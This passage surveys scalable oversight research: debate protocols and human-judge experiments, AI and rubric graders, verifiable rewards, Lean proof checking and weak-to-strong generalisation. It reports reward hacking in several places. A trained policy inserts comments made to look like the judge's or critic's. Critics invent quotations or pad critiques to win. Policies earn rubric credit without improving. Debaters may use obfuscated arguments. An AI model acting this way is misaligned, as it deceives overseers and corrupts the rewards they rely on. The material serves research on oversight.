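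The theoretical case for debate treats the judge as a fast algorithm, H, that answers yes or no. Alone, the judge can settle a question q by computing H(q). If a model supplies an answer x for the judge to check, as in ordinary RLHF, the judge can settle whether some x makes H(q, x) yes. If an opponent can then reply with any y, the judge can settle whether some x makes H(q, x, y) yes for every y. Each further round adds another layer to the question. With perfect play and enough rounds, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

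Counting the primes below 2²⁰ (about a million) shows how debate saves the judge work. One debater claims a total and gives separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong, and the opponent identifies a wrong one. The first debater then splits that half, and so on. After 20 splits only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge does 20 additions and one primality check instead of about a million.

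### When a lie is hard to expose

The proposal depends on the claim that, in a debate, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question, and the claim can fail in several ways.

The opponent may know that an answer is wrong without knowing where the mistake is. In the prime-counting example, the opponent has to work out at every step which half is wrong, and this may take as much computing as finding the total. A debater can exploit this with a long argument whose flaw neither side can locate. Researchers call these obfuscated arguments, and Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues have proposed modified protocols to deal with them.

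The judge also needs evidence that the debaters can't fake. Irving and colleagues point out that two models can't usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody reveals the coin. Quotations from a document work well because software can confirm that they are genuine, though even genuine ones can mislead.

Systematic errors by the judge are another problem, because debaters can steer towards them. Suppose a judge gets 1% of small questions wrong, and a dishonest debater can choose which of 200 such questions the debate ends on. If the errors are independent, there is an 87% chance that the judge is wrong about at least one. An honest opponent will try to steer elsewhere, but the judge's error rate can still be higher in debates than on randomly chosen questions.

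In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues asked whether the claim holds beyond statements that are easy to check, and whether people can judge debaters who are better than they are at persuading and deceiving. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) gives some reason for concern. When people weren't confident of an answer, language models persuaded them of false claims as easily as true ones. People resisted falsehoods better when they were already confident in the truth, but 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. But those were conversations with a single model, and debate is supposed to help by adding an opponent.

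### Experiments with human judges

The first experiments found that debate did not help judges. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to read passages of about 5,000 words, mostly science fiction. For each question, one writer argued for the right answer and another for a tempting wrong one. Each argument could have at most 500 characters and three short quotations. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer.

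The 194 judges had 90 seconds per question. Some had only the passage, some also had the quotations, and some had the quotations and the arguments. Judges were least accurate with the passage alone and most accurate with the passage and quotations. Adding the arguments brought no improvement.

The two writers hadn't responded to each other, which might have made the wrong arguments too hard to reject. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments. Judges still did about as well without any arguments as with them.

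Later experiments hid the passage from the judge completely. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited people from New York University's debate team and compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is right half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancy. A comparison with less skilled AI debaters suggested that greater skill makes judges more accurate in debate but less accurate in consultancy.

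Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had language models debate questions about a story that the judge could not see. Human judges were right 88% of the time after reading debates, compared with 60% without help. Weaker models acting as judges were right 76% of the time with debates and 48% without. Judges also became more accurate when the researchers optimised the debaters for persuasiveness. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, also hid the story from the judge and found that training debaters to win improved accuracy.

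These results conflict less than they seem to. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments helped judges beyond what quotations did, and their quotations did help. In the later studies, judges could get quotations only from the debaters, so the debaters' work in finding evidence could explain much of the benefit. Raters checking Gemini's sentences also benefited from selected quotations, but not from seeing two opposed outputs. However, the later debates were also longer, and the debaters were more skilled or specially optimised, so it is hard to say how much each difference contributed.

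Consultancy with assigned answers is also a weak baseline for debate. If the adviser is assigned the wrong answer half the time, a judge who always believes it will be right 50% of the time. If the adviser could choose its answer and was right 90% of the time, the same judge would be right 90% of the time. Assigning the answer is a reasonable way to test whether judges can resist a dishonest model, but beating this kind of consultancy doesn't show that debate beats ordinary advice.

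### Lacking information and lacking ability

Hiding a passage from the judge is a convenient way to make the debaters more capable than the judge, but it doesn't fully reproduce a difference in ability. A judge who hasn't read a story may need only one quotation from it. A judge who can't follow a proof may already have the full text, so quoting a line won't help. Explaining the line might help, but the judge would then have to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

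In a 2024 study, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debates in which the judge, a weaker model, could see everything the debaters saw. This is much closer to the situation of a rater checking a long program or technical report. Debate didn't consistently do better than letting the judge answer directly, a less encouraging result than in debates where passages were hidden from the judge.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate with human judges and no hidden passage. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments, including nuclear fusion and quantum computers. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges weren't experts, and the researchers told them not to look anything up. The judges chose between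 the two statements before and after the debate.

| What people read | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, before a discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| A debate, before a discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| A debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Arguments from one adviser | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

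In the second and third rows, people gave the "after" answer before their discussion began. Only the rise in the first row is statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

That group started below the 50% expected from guessing, which left more room to improve. Its final score of 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing, since 92 people tossing coins would land at least that far from 50% about one time in six. The first three groups all read debates and answered the same question again, so combining them is reasonable. Together, these 324 people went from 48% to 59%, which is a smaller rise than the headline figure, but the final score is clearly above chance.

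People also changed their minds in the right direction more often than random switching would explain. In the first group, 19 of the 54 people who began with the wrong answer switched to the right one, and only 4 of the 38 who began with the right answer switched to the wrong one. Among people who read a single adviser's arguments, average confidence rose from 57% to 73%, but accuracy did not improve.

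The choice of topics may have favoured the honest debater. For all ten, the true position is that the discovery or technology exists, or that scientists are making progress on it. A debater can support that kind of claim with an example, such as Concorde in a debate about supersonic aircraft. Debate might help less when the truth is that something doesn't exist, doesn't work or hasn't been shown. Carro and colleagues also wrote the statements themselves and didn't have experts check them.

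They suggest that the benefit carries over to related subtopics, because accuracy there was similar after the debate. The evidence for this is weak, because the 58.4% accuracy has a confidence interval of 49% to 67%, which includes chance, and the question asked before the debate was different.

Combining judges' votes looks more useful. When the researchers put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% across 72 groups. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy.

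Weaker models did not benefit in the same way as people. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the AI judges had little to gain because they already knew many of the facts, but that doesn't explain why a debate would make a judge less accurate. A developer who replaces human judges with models to save money can't assume that the results for people apply to the models.

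### Debate as a source of reward

Debate must produce accurate rewards to be useful in training. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether it does, without training any models. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and the same model, acting as a critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The study compared this with a version of consultancy in which the proposer defended its own solution and there was no critic.

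The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles, and tried five pairs of debater and judge. They scored each judge by macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge can't score high by giving the same verdict every time. Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points for three pairs and made no clear difference for the other two.

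Where debate helped, the judge's false positive rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, and the judge rejected about as many correct solutions as before. For training, reducing false positives is more valuable than reducing false negatives, because rewarding a wrong solution trains the policy to produce more like it.

Elasky and colleagues found that the pairs that benefited differed from the others in two ways: the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just repeating them. In one pair that didn't benefit, the judge did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairs, but it suggests an easy test before training: measuring whether the critic beats the judge and whether the judge keeps checking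 when it has a critic.

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. Debate may therefore offer little beyond a single good critique for labelling answers. Such a critique is closer to what CriticGPT gives human raters than to the long exchanges in the original theory.

Better labels don't guarantee a better policy, because the policy can learn to exploit the errors that remain. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout.

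The policy solved a problem in one role and criticised the solution in another. The judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest, so a 6–2 vote for the solver gave them 0.75 and 0.25. Kenton and colleagues compared this with training on the same judge's verdicts without a critic (a form of AI feedback) and with training on rewards based on the known answers.

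| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge, no critic | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while the reward kept rising |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy held |
| Known answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

At its peak, debate closed 45% of the accuracy gap between using the AI judge alone and using known answers, or only about two points. More importantly, accuracy didn't fall afterwards. On tasks with no answer key, developers can't see when accuracy peaks, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

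Without a critic, the policy learned to fool the judge directly by inserting comments into its solutions that were made to look as if they came from the judge or the critic. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. Under debate, the policy didn't learn to do this, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

Slower training may explain some of the difference. Kenton and colleagues used a learning rate four times lower for debate to keep training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. A policy that learns more slowly will probably take longer to discover how to fool the judge.

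The critic also learned to hack its reward. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 50–150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will exploit the judge unless developers restrict it. A critic told to be honest and confirm correct solutions learned the same nitpicking as one told to attack.

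They also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its verdicts to 50 words. The critic then won by inventing quotations and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable and nearly restored the accuracy achieved with the normal judge. Rebuttals can therefore help during training, even though they did not improve Elasky and colleagues' labels.

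A team led by L. Wells also trained models through debate on mathematics in 2026. The policy's accuracy rose, but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues think the two teams' results differed partly because the Wells team used easier problems, most of which its policy could solve before training.

In both reward studies, the judge sees the whole question and the solution, which avoids the hidden-passage problem and makes them better evidence than the story experiments about models that are more able than their judge. But the judges were models, and the researchers chose tasks with checkable answers so they could measure the results. Neither study shows whether a person could use a critic's objections to judge a research plan, where it may be impossible to settle whether a plausible objection is right.

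### Asking the models to resolve their disagreement

Debate rewards models for winning, which may encourage them to defend an answer after they have good reason to abandon it. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes having them cooperate instead. Two models that disagree look for the crux, the claim or step responsible for their disagreement. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, for up to five rounds, before a weaker model gives the final verdict.

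The researchers tested this on 620 expert-level questions where exactly one of the two models had started with the right answer.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Two models advise the judge separately | 57.0% |
| Cooperative resolution | 62.1% |
| Stronger adviser alone | 64.6% |

Because one of the two answers was always right, a judge could score 50% by picking at random. Debate therefore gave these judges no useful information about which to choose. Cooperation did better than debate, but slightly worse than using the stronger model's original answer. A developer might not know which model is stronger on a new kind of question, though past test results would be a reasonable guide.

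The judge contributed very little. The two models reached agreement on at least 96% of questions, and GPT-4o-mini, as judge, accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. The method works mainly by getting the models to correct each other. If one persuades the other to accept a wrong answer, the judge will almost certainly approve it. On the hardest questions, accuracy was about 38% when GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 cooperated, compared with 57% when they advised the judge separately.

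Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow their instructions and reason reliably, and accept that both methods are vulnerable to dishonest models. They also haven't used cooperative resolution in training. If a judge who approves nearly every agreement determined a policy's reward, the policy could earn that reward just by agreeing.

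## Rubrics, AI graders and automatic checks in place of human ratings

When a model judges debates, people don't have to read the individual answers. Developers can also avoid this reading without debates. A model can compare answers using written principles or score them against a list of criteria, and for some tasks a program can check them. People still write the principles, criteria and tests, but they do so before seeing the answers, so a mistake in them affects every answer scored afterwards.

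### Comparisons made by a model

Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) is the best-known early version of AI feedback. A model read two answers to a prompt and picked the one that better fit a principle written by people, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful answer. Anthropic then trained a reward model on these choices in the usual way. It used AI feedback only for harmlessness and kept using human comparisons for helpfulness.

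A model can compare two long reports in seconds, but it may not choose the one experts prefer. Lv and colleagues tested several models on the research reports that their experts had compared. GPT-5 picked the experts' preferred report 59.9% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 57.2% and the much smaller Qwen3-14B 53.7%. Guessing would score 50%. The comparisons were hard because the researchers had already removed the weaker reports.

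AI judges also make systematic errors. Some favour length, as in the debate experiments, and some are too lenient. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had five models decide whether answers met particular criteria, then compared their verdicts with the majority view of three stronger models. GPT-5 disagreed with the majority on about 7% of medical verdicts, and its errors were slightly more often lenient than strict. Qwen3-30B-A3B disagreed on 38%, nearly always because it gave credit that the majority refused.

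The paper reports a false positive rate (37.1% for Qwen3-30B-A3B), but the figures add up only if this is the share of all verdicts that wrongly give credit. The false positive rate defined for raters is a share of only the criteria that an answer fails to meet, so it must be higher.

An AI judge, like an AI assistant, is less useful when it shares the policy's mistakes. Suppose a policy gets 20 of 100 questions wrong. A judge that misses one error in ten at random accepts two of the wrong answers. If the judge shares the policy's mistakes on ten of those questions and misses one in ten of the rest, it accepts 11. A second judge won't help with those ten if it learned the same mistakes from the same websites.

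Mahmoud and colleagues found some evidence that AI judges share weaknesses. During training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, but the two models made almost the same mix of mistakes. The researchers conclude that models have basic limitations in checking criteria. However, both judges come from OpenAI, and a third OpenAI model described the mistakes before the researchers grouped them, so the similarity may partly result from using models from one developer.

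### Scoring an answer against a rubric

A rubric replaces one overall verdict with several smaller ones. Each question has its own weighted criteria, and a model decides which of them an answer meets. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives the simplest form of the reward:

R = Σₖ wₖsₖ / Σₖ wₖ

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and sₖ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Suppose someone asks whether they can take two medicines together, and the combination is dangerous.

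| Criterion | Weight | Short, correct answer | Long, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns against taking them together | 5 | Met | Not met |
| Explains what each medicine does | 3 | Not met | Met |
| Lists common side effects | 2 | Not met | Met |
| Suggests asking a pharmacist | 2 | Not met | Met |
| **Reward** | | **5/12 = 0.42** | **7/12 = 0.58** |

When a rubric score is a weighted sum of criteria, a wrong answer can score higher than a correct one even if the grader makes no mistakes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of weighted sums, because meeting easy criteria can make up for missing a critical one.

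One remedy is a criterion with a negative weight. If an answer loses 5 points for telling the reader that the combination is safe, the wrong answer's reward falls to (7 − 5)/12, or 0.17. Another is to give credit for a group of criteria only when an answer meets all of them, but grouping all four criteria here would also give the short, correct answer no credit. Both remedies require the rubric's writer to know which mistake matters most.

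Rubrics make good use of scarce expertise. Once a doctor has written a criterion such as "warns against taking the two medicines together", it can help score thousands of answers to that question, whereas comparing two answers judges only those two. Doctors wrote the criteria for HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations for testing models. Having experts write criteria is too expensive for most training data, so developers increasingly have models write the rubrics as well.

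### Rubrics learned from expert preferences

Lv and colleagues tried to keep some of the experts' judgement by training a model to write rubrics that match their preferences. The model writes a rubric for a research question, and another model uses it to score two reports on that question. The rubric writer gets a reward of +1 if the report that experts preferred scores higher and −1 otherwise. It can also get a reward for a rubric that an AI judge rates as coherent and relevant, and it loses a point if a program can't read the rubric.

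The researchers then used different rubrics to train the same research agent. The benchmark scores come from AI judges.

| Rubrics used to train the agent | Agreement with experts | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 41.8 |
| General criteria written by people | 48.8% | 42.9 |
| Written by GPT-5 for each question | 60.8% | 43.4 |
| Written by a model that imitates GPT-5's rubrics | About 60% | 43.4 |
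| Written by the model trained on expert preferences | 65.7% | 49.3 |

The score in the last row is a large improvement, and it is close to the 49.7 that the benchmark's leaderboard gives for Google's Gemini research agent. But agreement with experts doesn't predict the benchmark scores very well. Replacing the general criteria with GPT-5's rubrics raised agreement by 12 points but the benchmark score by only half a point, while a further 5-point rise in agreement came with a gain of almost 6 points on the benchmark. The benchmark measures comprehensiveness, depth, readability and how well a report follows instructions, but not factual accuracy, so a report could score higher while containing more errors.

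A model trained on experts' labels may be able to exceed the 71.4% agreement between pairs of experts, which Lv and colleagues call a "practical upper bound" for such a model. The model predicts the majority vote of three experts, which can be easier than predicting one expert's choice. A score of 65.7% may therefore leave more room for improvement than the bound suggests.

The ceiling on a model's score depends on why experts disagree. If they all agree on some pairs of reports and in effect choose at random on the others, a model can match the majority vote at most 71.4% of the time on average. If instead one report in every pair is more popular, and each expert independently picks it 83% of the time, two experts still agree about 71% of the time, but a model that always identified the more popular report would match the majority vote about 92% of the time. The published agreement figures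 fit both explanations, so the ceiling is at least 71.4%.

Even a correctly calculated ceiling would limit only how well a model can predict the experts. If the experts' majority vote favours the less accurate report in 20% of pairs, a grader that always recognises the more accurate one agrees with the majority 80% of the time, while a grader that copies the majority's choices, mistakes included, agrees 100% of the time. Agreement with raters is therefore a good target for matters of taste but a doubtful one for facts the raters may have got wrong.

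### Meeting the criteria without improving

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI studied what happens when a model trains against a rubric for a long time. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the same answers with the same rubrics but took no part in training.

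With the weaker grader, the reward kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. The researchers looked at the criteria that the policy had newly earned credit for since the previous check. On medical questions, the whole panel rejected 39% of those credits at first and 65% later. On science questions, the figure rose from 63% to 75%. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

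The grader wrongly gave credit in three ways, about equally often. It credited answers that met only some parts of a criterion, answers that only implied the required point, and answers that made a related point instead. A person skimming an answer with a checklist could easily make the same mistakes.

A stronger grader can't fix a rubric that leaves something out. The panel compared medical answers from the original model and from the policy trained with the stronger grader. It preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged without them.

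| Quality judged without the rubric | Change after training, on a 7-point scale |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The content of the rubrics probably explains this. About 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. A rubric writer can fairly easily list the facts an answer should mention, but not every way it might mislead. During training, answers became longer and made more factual claims, including more incorrect ones.

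The judges that preferred the original model were other AI models, not doctors. AI judges often favour long answers, but here they preferred the shorter ones, so that bias is unlikely to explain the result. The size of the policy may matter more, because a small model that tries to cover more facts will get many of them wrong, whereas a larger one might know them. The researchers also trained larger policies, which exploited the weaker grader just as much, but the comparison without rubrics covers only the small one.

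To help developers decide when to stop training, Mahmoud and colleagues propose a test that needs no outside judge. They give the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 training steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. But that score also depends on the rubric, so the test can't detect a fault that the rubric doesn't cover.

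Other researchers have tried to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, and *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in a rubric and repairs them before training starts. Leaving criteria out makes it harder for a model to tailor its answers to a fixed list, but it doesn't add criteria that the rubric's writers missed.

### Unit tests and reference answers

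Verifiable rewards come from reference answers or program tests, without an AI judge, so a confident tone does not raise the reward. Yang and colleagues point out that people still influence the reward through the reference answer or tests that come with each task.

Suppose the task is to write a program that identifies leap years, and the tests are 2023, 2024 and 2000. A program that accepts every year divisible by 4 passes all three and earns full reward. But it wrongly accepts 1900, because a year ending in 00 is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400.

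More tests wouldn't necessarily expose the mistake. The program is wrong about only three years in every 400, so testing it on 100 random years would catch the error 53% of the time. Testing the year 1900 would always catch it, but only someone who knows the rule would think to do that. A reviewer who didn't know the rule might well approve the code too.

Reference answers have a different gap, because they check only the final answer and not the reasoning behind it. A policy that guesses at random on a multiple-choice question with four options earns full reward a quarter of the time. A policy can also earn full reward by making two mistakes that cancel out. This matters less if people want only the final answer, but a user who relies on the explanation may learn something false.

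Mathematical proofs have no final answer to compare, so graders must check the argument itself. In June 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao said of training models on long proofs, "You can't hire enough humans to grade those." The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* quotes him and reports that an OpenAI model soon afterwards solved five of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Three former medallists graded those proofs by hand, which is feasible for six problems but not for the millions of attempts that training can involve.

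### What a proof checker guarantees

Proof checkers can do some of this grading. The best known is Lean, a programming language in which people or models write mathematical statements and proofs. The computer checks every step, regardless of the proof's length or its author's confidence. If Lean accepts a proof that has no gaps or extra assumptions, the formal statement follows from Lean's basic axioms, barring a fault in Lean itself.

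The guarantee covers only the formal statement, which may not match what its author meant. For example, Lean's natural numbers don't include negative numbers, so 3 − 5 equals 0. If someone uses them to express "a is at least b" as "a − b is at least 0", the statement is true for any a and b. Lean will accept the proof, and a person has to notice that it doesn't show that a is at least b.

Lean is a safer reward when people write the formal statement and the policy supplies only the proof, because the policy then has very little room to cheat. If the policy writes both, it can earn the reward by stating and proving something easier.

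A formal proof that passes the checker is also weak evidence that the ordinary-language proof it was translated from is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model returned a valid proof with the correct factors, so Lean confirmed the theorem even though the original argument was wrong.

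In September 2026, OpenAI published a paper and Lean code for its announced solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the paper and the code. One lemma in the paper bounds a function and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest result in the Lean code needs m + 5 derivatives, so it is weaker, and its proof is different. Elsewhere, both the bound and the argument for it differ.

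The researchers don't claim the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch still matters to mathematicians who want to use a lemma from the paper, because Lean may never have checked that lemma.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can guarantee a faithful translation of mathematical text in general, because ordinary language is ambiguous. People can still check a particular translation. To make this easier, *Unit* (2026) suggests giving each idea in the written proof one formal definition with the same name, and each lemma or step its own formal counterpart. Readers can then compare the two versions piece by piece, though matching names don't prove that the meanings match.

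### Hundreds of manuscripts at once

Much checking remains for OpenAI's next large release, from October 6, 2026. It contains 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results followed one fixed procedure, and that each took ChatGPT Pro an average of about three hours of computing.

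About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof. If each family has one main result, about 216 have no such proof. If a specialist needed 40 hours to check each of these, checking them all would take 8,640 hours, or more than four years of full-time work, and few people would be qualified to check any given result. OpenAI had been more selective in August, when it released ten results, all with complete Lean proofs (Quartz, 2026).

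Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated one manuscript's argument and that two others depended on the same faulty construction. OpenAI also revised 14 more, in some cases to repair proofs or correct claims, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Lean would reject a proof that relied on a sign error, but the error could survive in a manuscript if the Lean proof took a different route.

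These numbers don't give the overall error rate, because nobody has checked all the manuscripts. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), the mathematician Andrew Sutherland says he expects most results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors that may be serious. He is mainly worried about the results without Lean proofs.

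The other 42% also need some human attention. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer noted in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Checking this is much less work than refereeing a proof, because a reader has to understand the statement and its definitions but can leave the argument to the computer. A proof checker therefore saves the most human effort when a short statement has a very long proof.

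Proof checkers don't measure whether a theorem is interesting or whether its proof explains anything, so people also have to decide which results are worth understanding. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert, looked at 30 manuscripts in his own area and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof. Another mathematician, Roland Bauerschmidt, dismissed some of the writing as AI slop.

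Even a single long result can be hard to review. On October 26, OpenAI said its model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it.

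### Checking long prose claim by claim

Few long answers can be written in Lean, but developers can break them into factual claims and have a model check each one against a source or web search results. The simplest reward is the share of claims that the evidence supports. People don't have to judge the answer as a whole, but they still decide which sources count as evidence.

This reward encourages a policy to make fewer claims. A report with 36 supported claims out of 40 earns 0.9. If the policy keeps only the ten claims most likely to be supported, and all ten are, it earns 1. Adding a claim raises the expected reward only if that claim is more likely to be supported than the report's average claim, so adding a useful claim with an 85% chance of being supported to the 40-claim report would lower its expected reward.

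Training for accuracy can shorten answers, as it did with Eisenstein and colleagues' summarisers. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), Xilun Chen and colleagues at Meta found that using a claim-by-claim score directly as the reward made answers less detailed or less relevant, so they added terms for detail and relevance. A policy whose answers become less relevant may be filling them with true but useless facts, which are the easiest to support.

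A developer can instead count the claims:

reward = supported claims − λ × unsupported claims

If a claim has probability p of being right and the checker is perfect, adding it changes the expected reward by p − λ(1 − p), where λ is the penalty for a wrong claim. This is positive when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ), so the claim must be more than 50% likely to be right when λ = 1, and more than 90% likely when λ = 9. The developer has to choose λ to suit the use, since a list of ideas to explore and a summary for a doctor need different values. With any fixed λ, the policy can keep raising its expected reward by adding safe claims, so the reward also needs some limit on length.

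The checker's mistakes change this threshold. If the checker accepts every true claim but also a fifth of the false ones, then with λ = 1 the policy gains by including any claim with more than a 37.5% chance of being right. It gains even more by learning which false claims the checker tends to accept. Huang and colleagues' best checker was right only about 83% of the time on claims from research reports.

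## Training on tasks people can judge and testing on harder ones

Rubrics and automatic checkers still have to score the hard answers. Developers could instead collect reliable feedback on tasks that people can judge and rely on the model to apply the same standard to harder ones. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalisation. A related design, weak-to-strong generalisation, trains the model on hard-task labels from a weaker supervisor that makes many mistakes. Researchers hope the model will do better than its supervisor.

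Both designs assume that a pretrained model can already tell good answers from bad ones to some extent, so the labels don't have to teach it the subject, only show it which distinction people care about. But labels on easy tasks fit both the rule "this answer is correct" and the rule "a rater would call this answer correct". The two rules give different results only on hard tasks, where raters are unreliable, so the training data can't show the model which one to follow.

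### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested the second design at OpenAI, with small models standing in for human raters:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Fine-tune a larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones.
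3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its performance is the ceiling.

They report the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1. In a small experiment with photographs, the supervisor was right 56.6% of the time, the student 64.2% and the ceiling model 74.9%, so the student's PGR was 7.6 / 18.3, or 42%. A model can have a high PGR without being accurate. A less capable student was right only 60.7% of the time but had a PGR of 58%, because its ceiling was just 63.7%.

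The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family.

| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but over 40% for some small gaps | Training a series of models, each slightly larger than the last |
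| Reward modelling | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | First training the student on the text of the answers, without the preferences |

Reward modelling is the closest of these tasks to RLHF and had the worst results. If a supervisor predicted 60% of preferences correctly and the ceiling were 75%, a PGR of 10% would bring the student only to 61.5%. The extra training on the answers' text raised the PGR by roughly 10–20 points. Burns and colleagues conclude that ordinary RLHF will probably scale poorly to models much more capable than people. They don't know why reward modelling did so much worse than the language tasks.

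The "correct" labels for reward modelling were human preferences from ChatGPT's training data, so the ceiling measures how well a model predicts those preferences, not true quality. The researchers also measured only the reward model's accuracy and didn't train a policy against it.

The confidence method had the largest effect on language tasks. It trains the student towards a mixture of the weak label and the student's own verdict:

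target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's verdict

If the supervisor gives a statement a 30% chance of being true, the student's verdict is "true", and α is 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training now pushes the student towards "true". With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the method raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. It also forces half of the student's verdicts in each batch to be "true", which suits these tasks because the researchers had balanced them between true and false. On other data, developers would have to estimate that share from the weak labels.

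### Mistakes that are easy to copy

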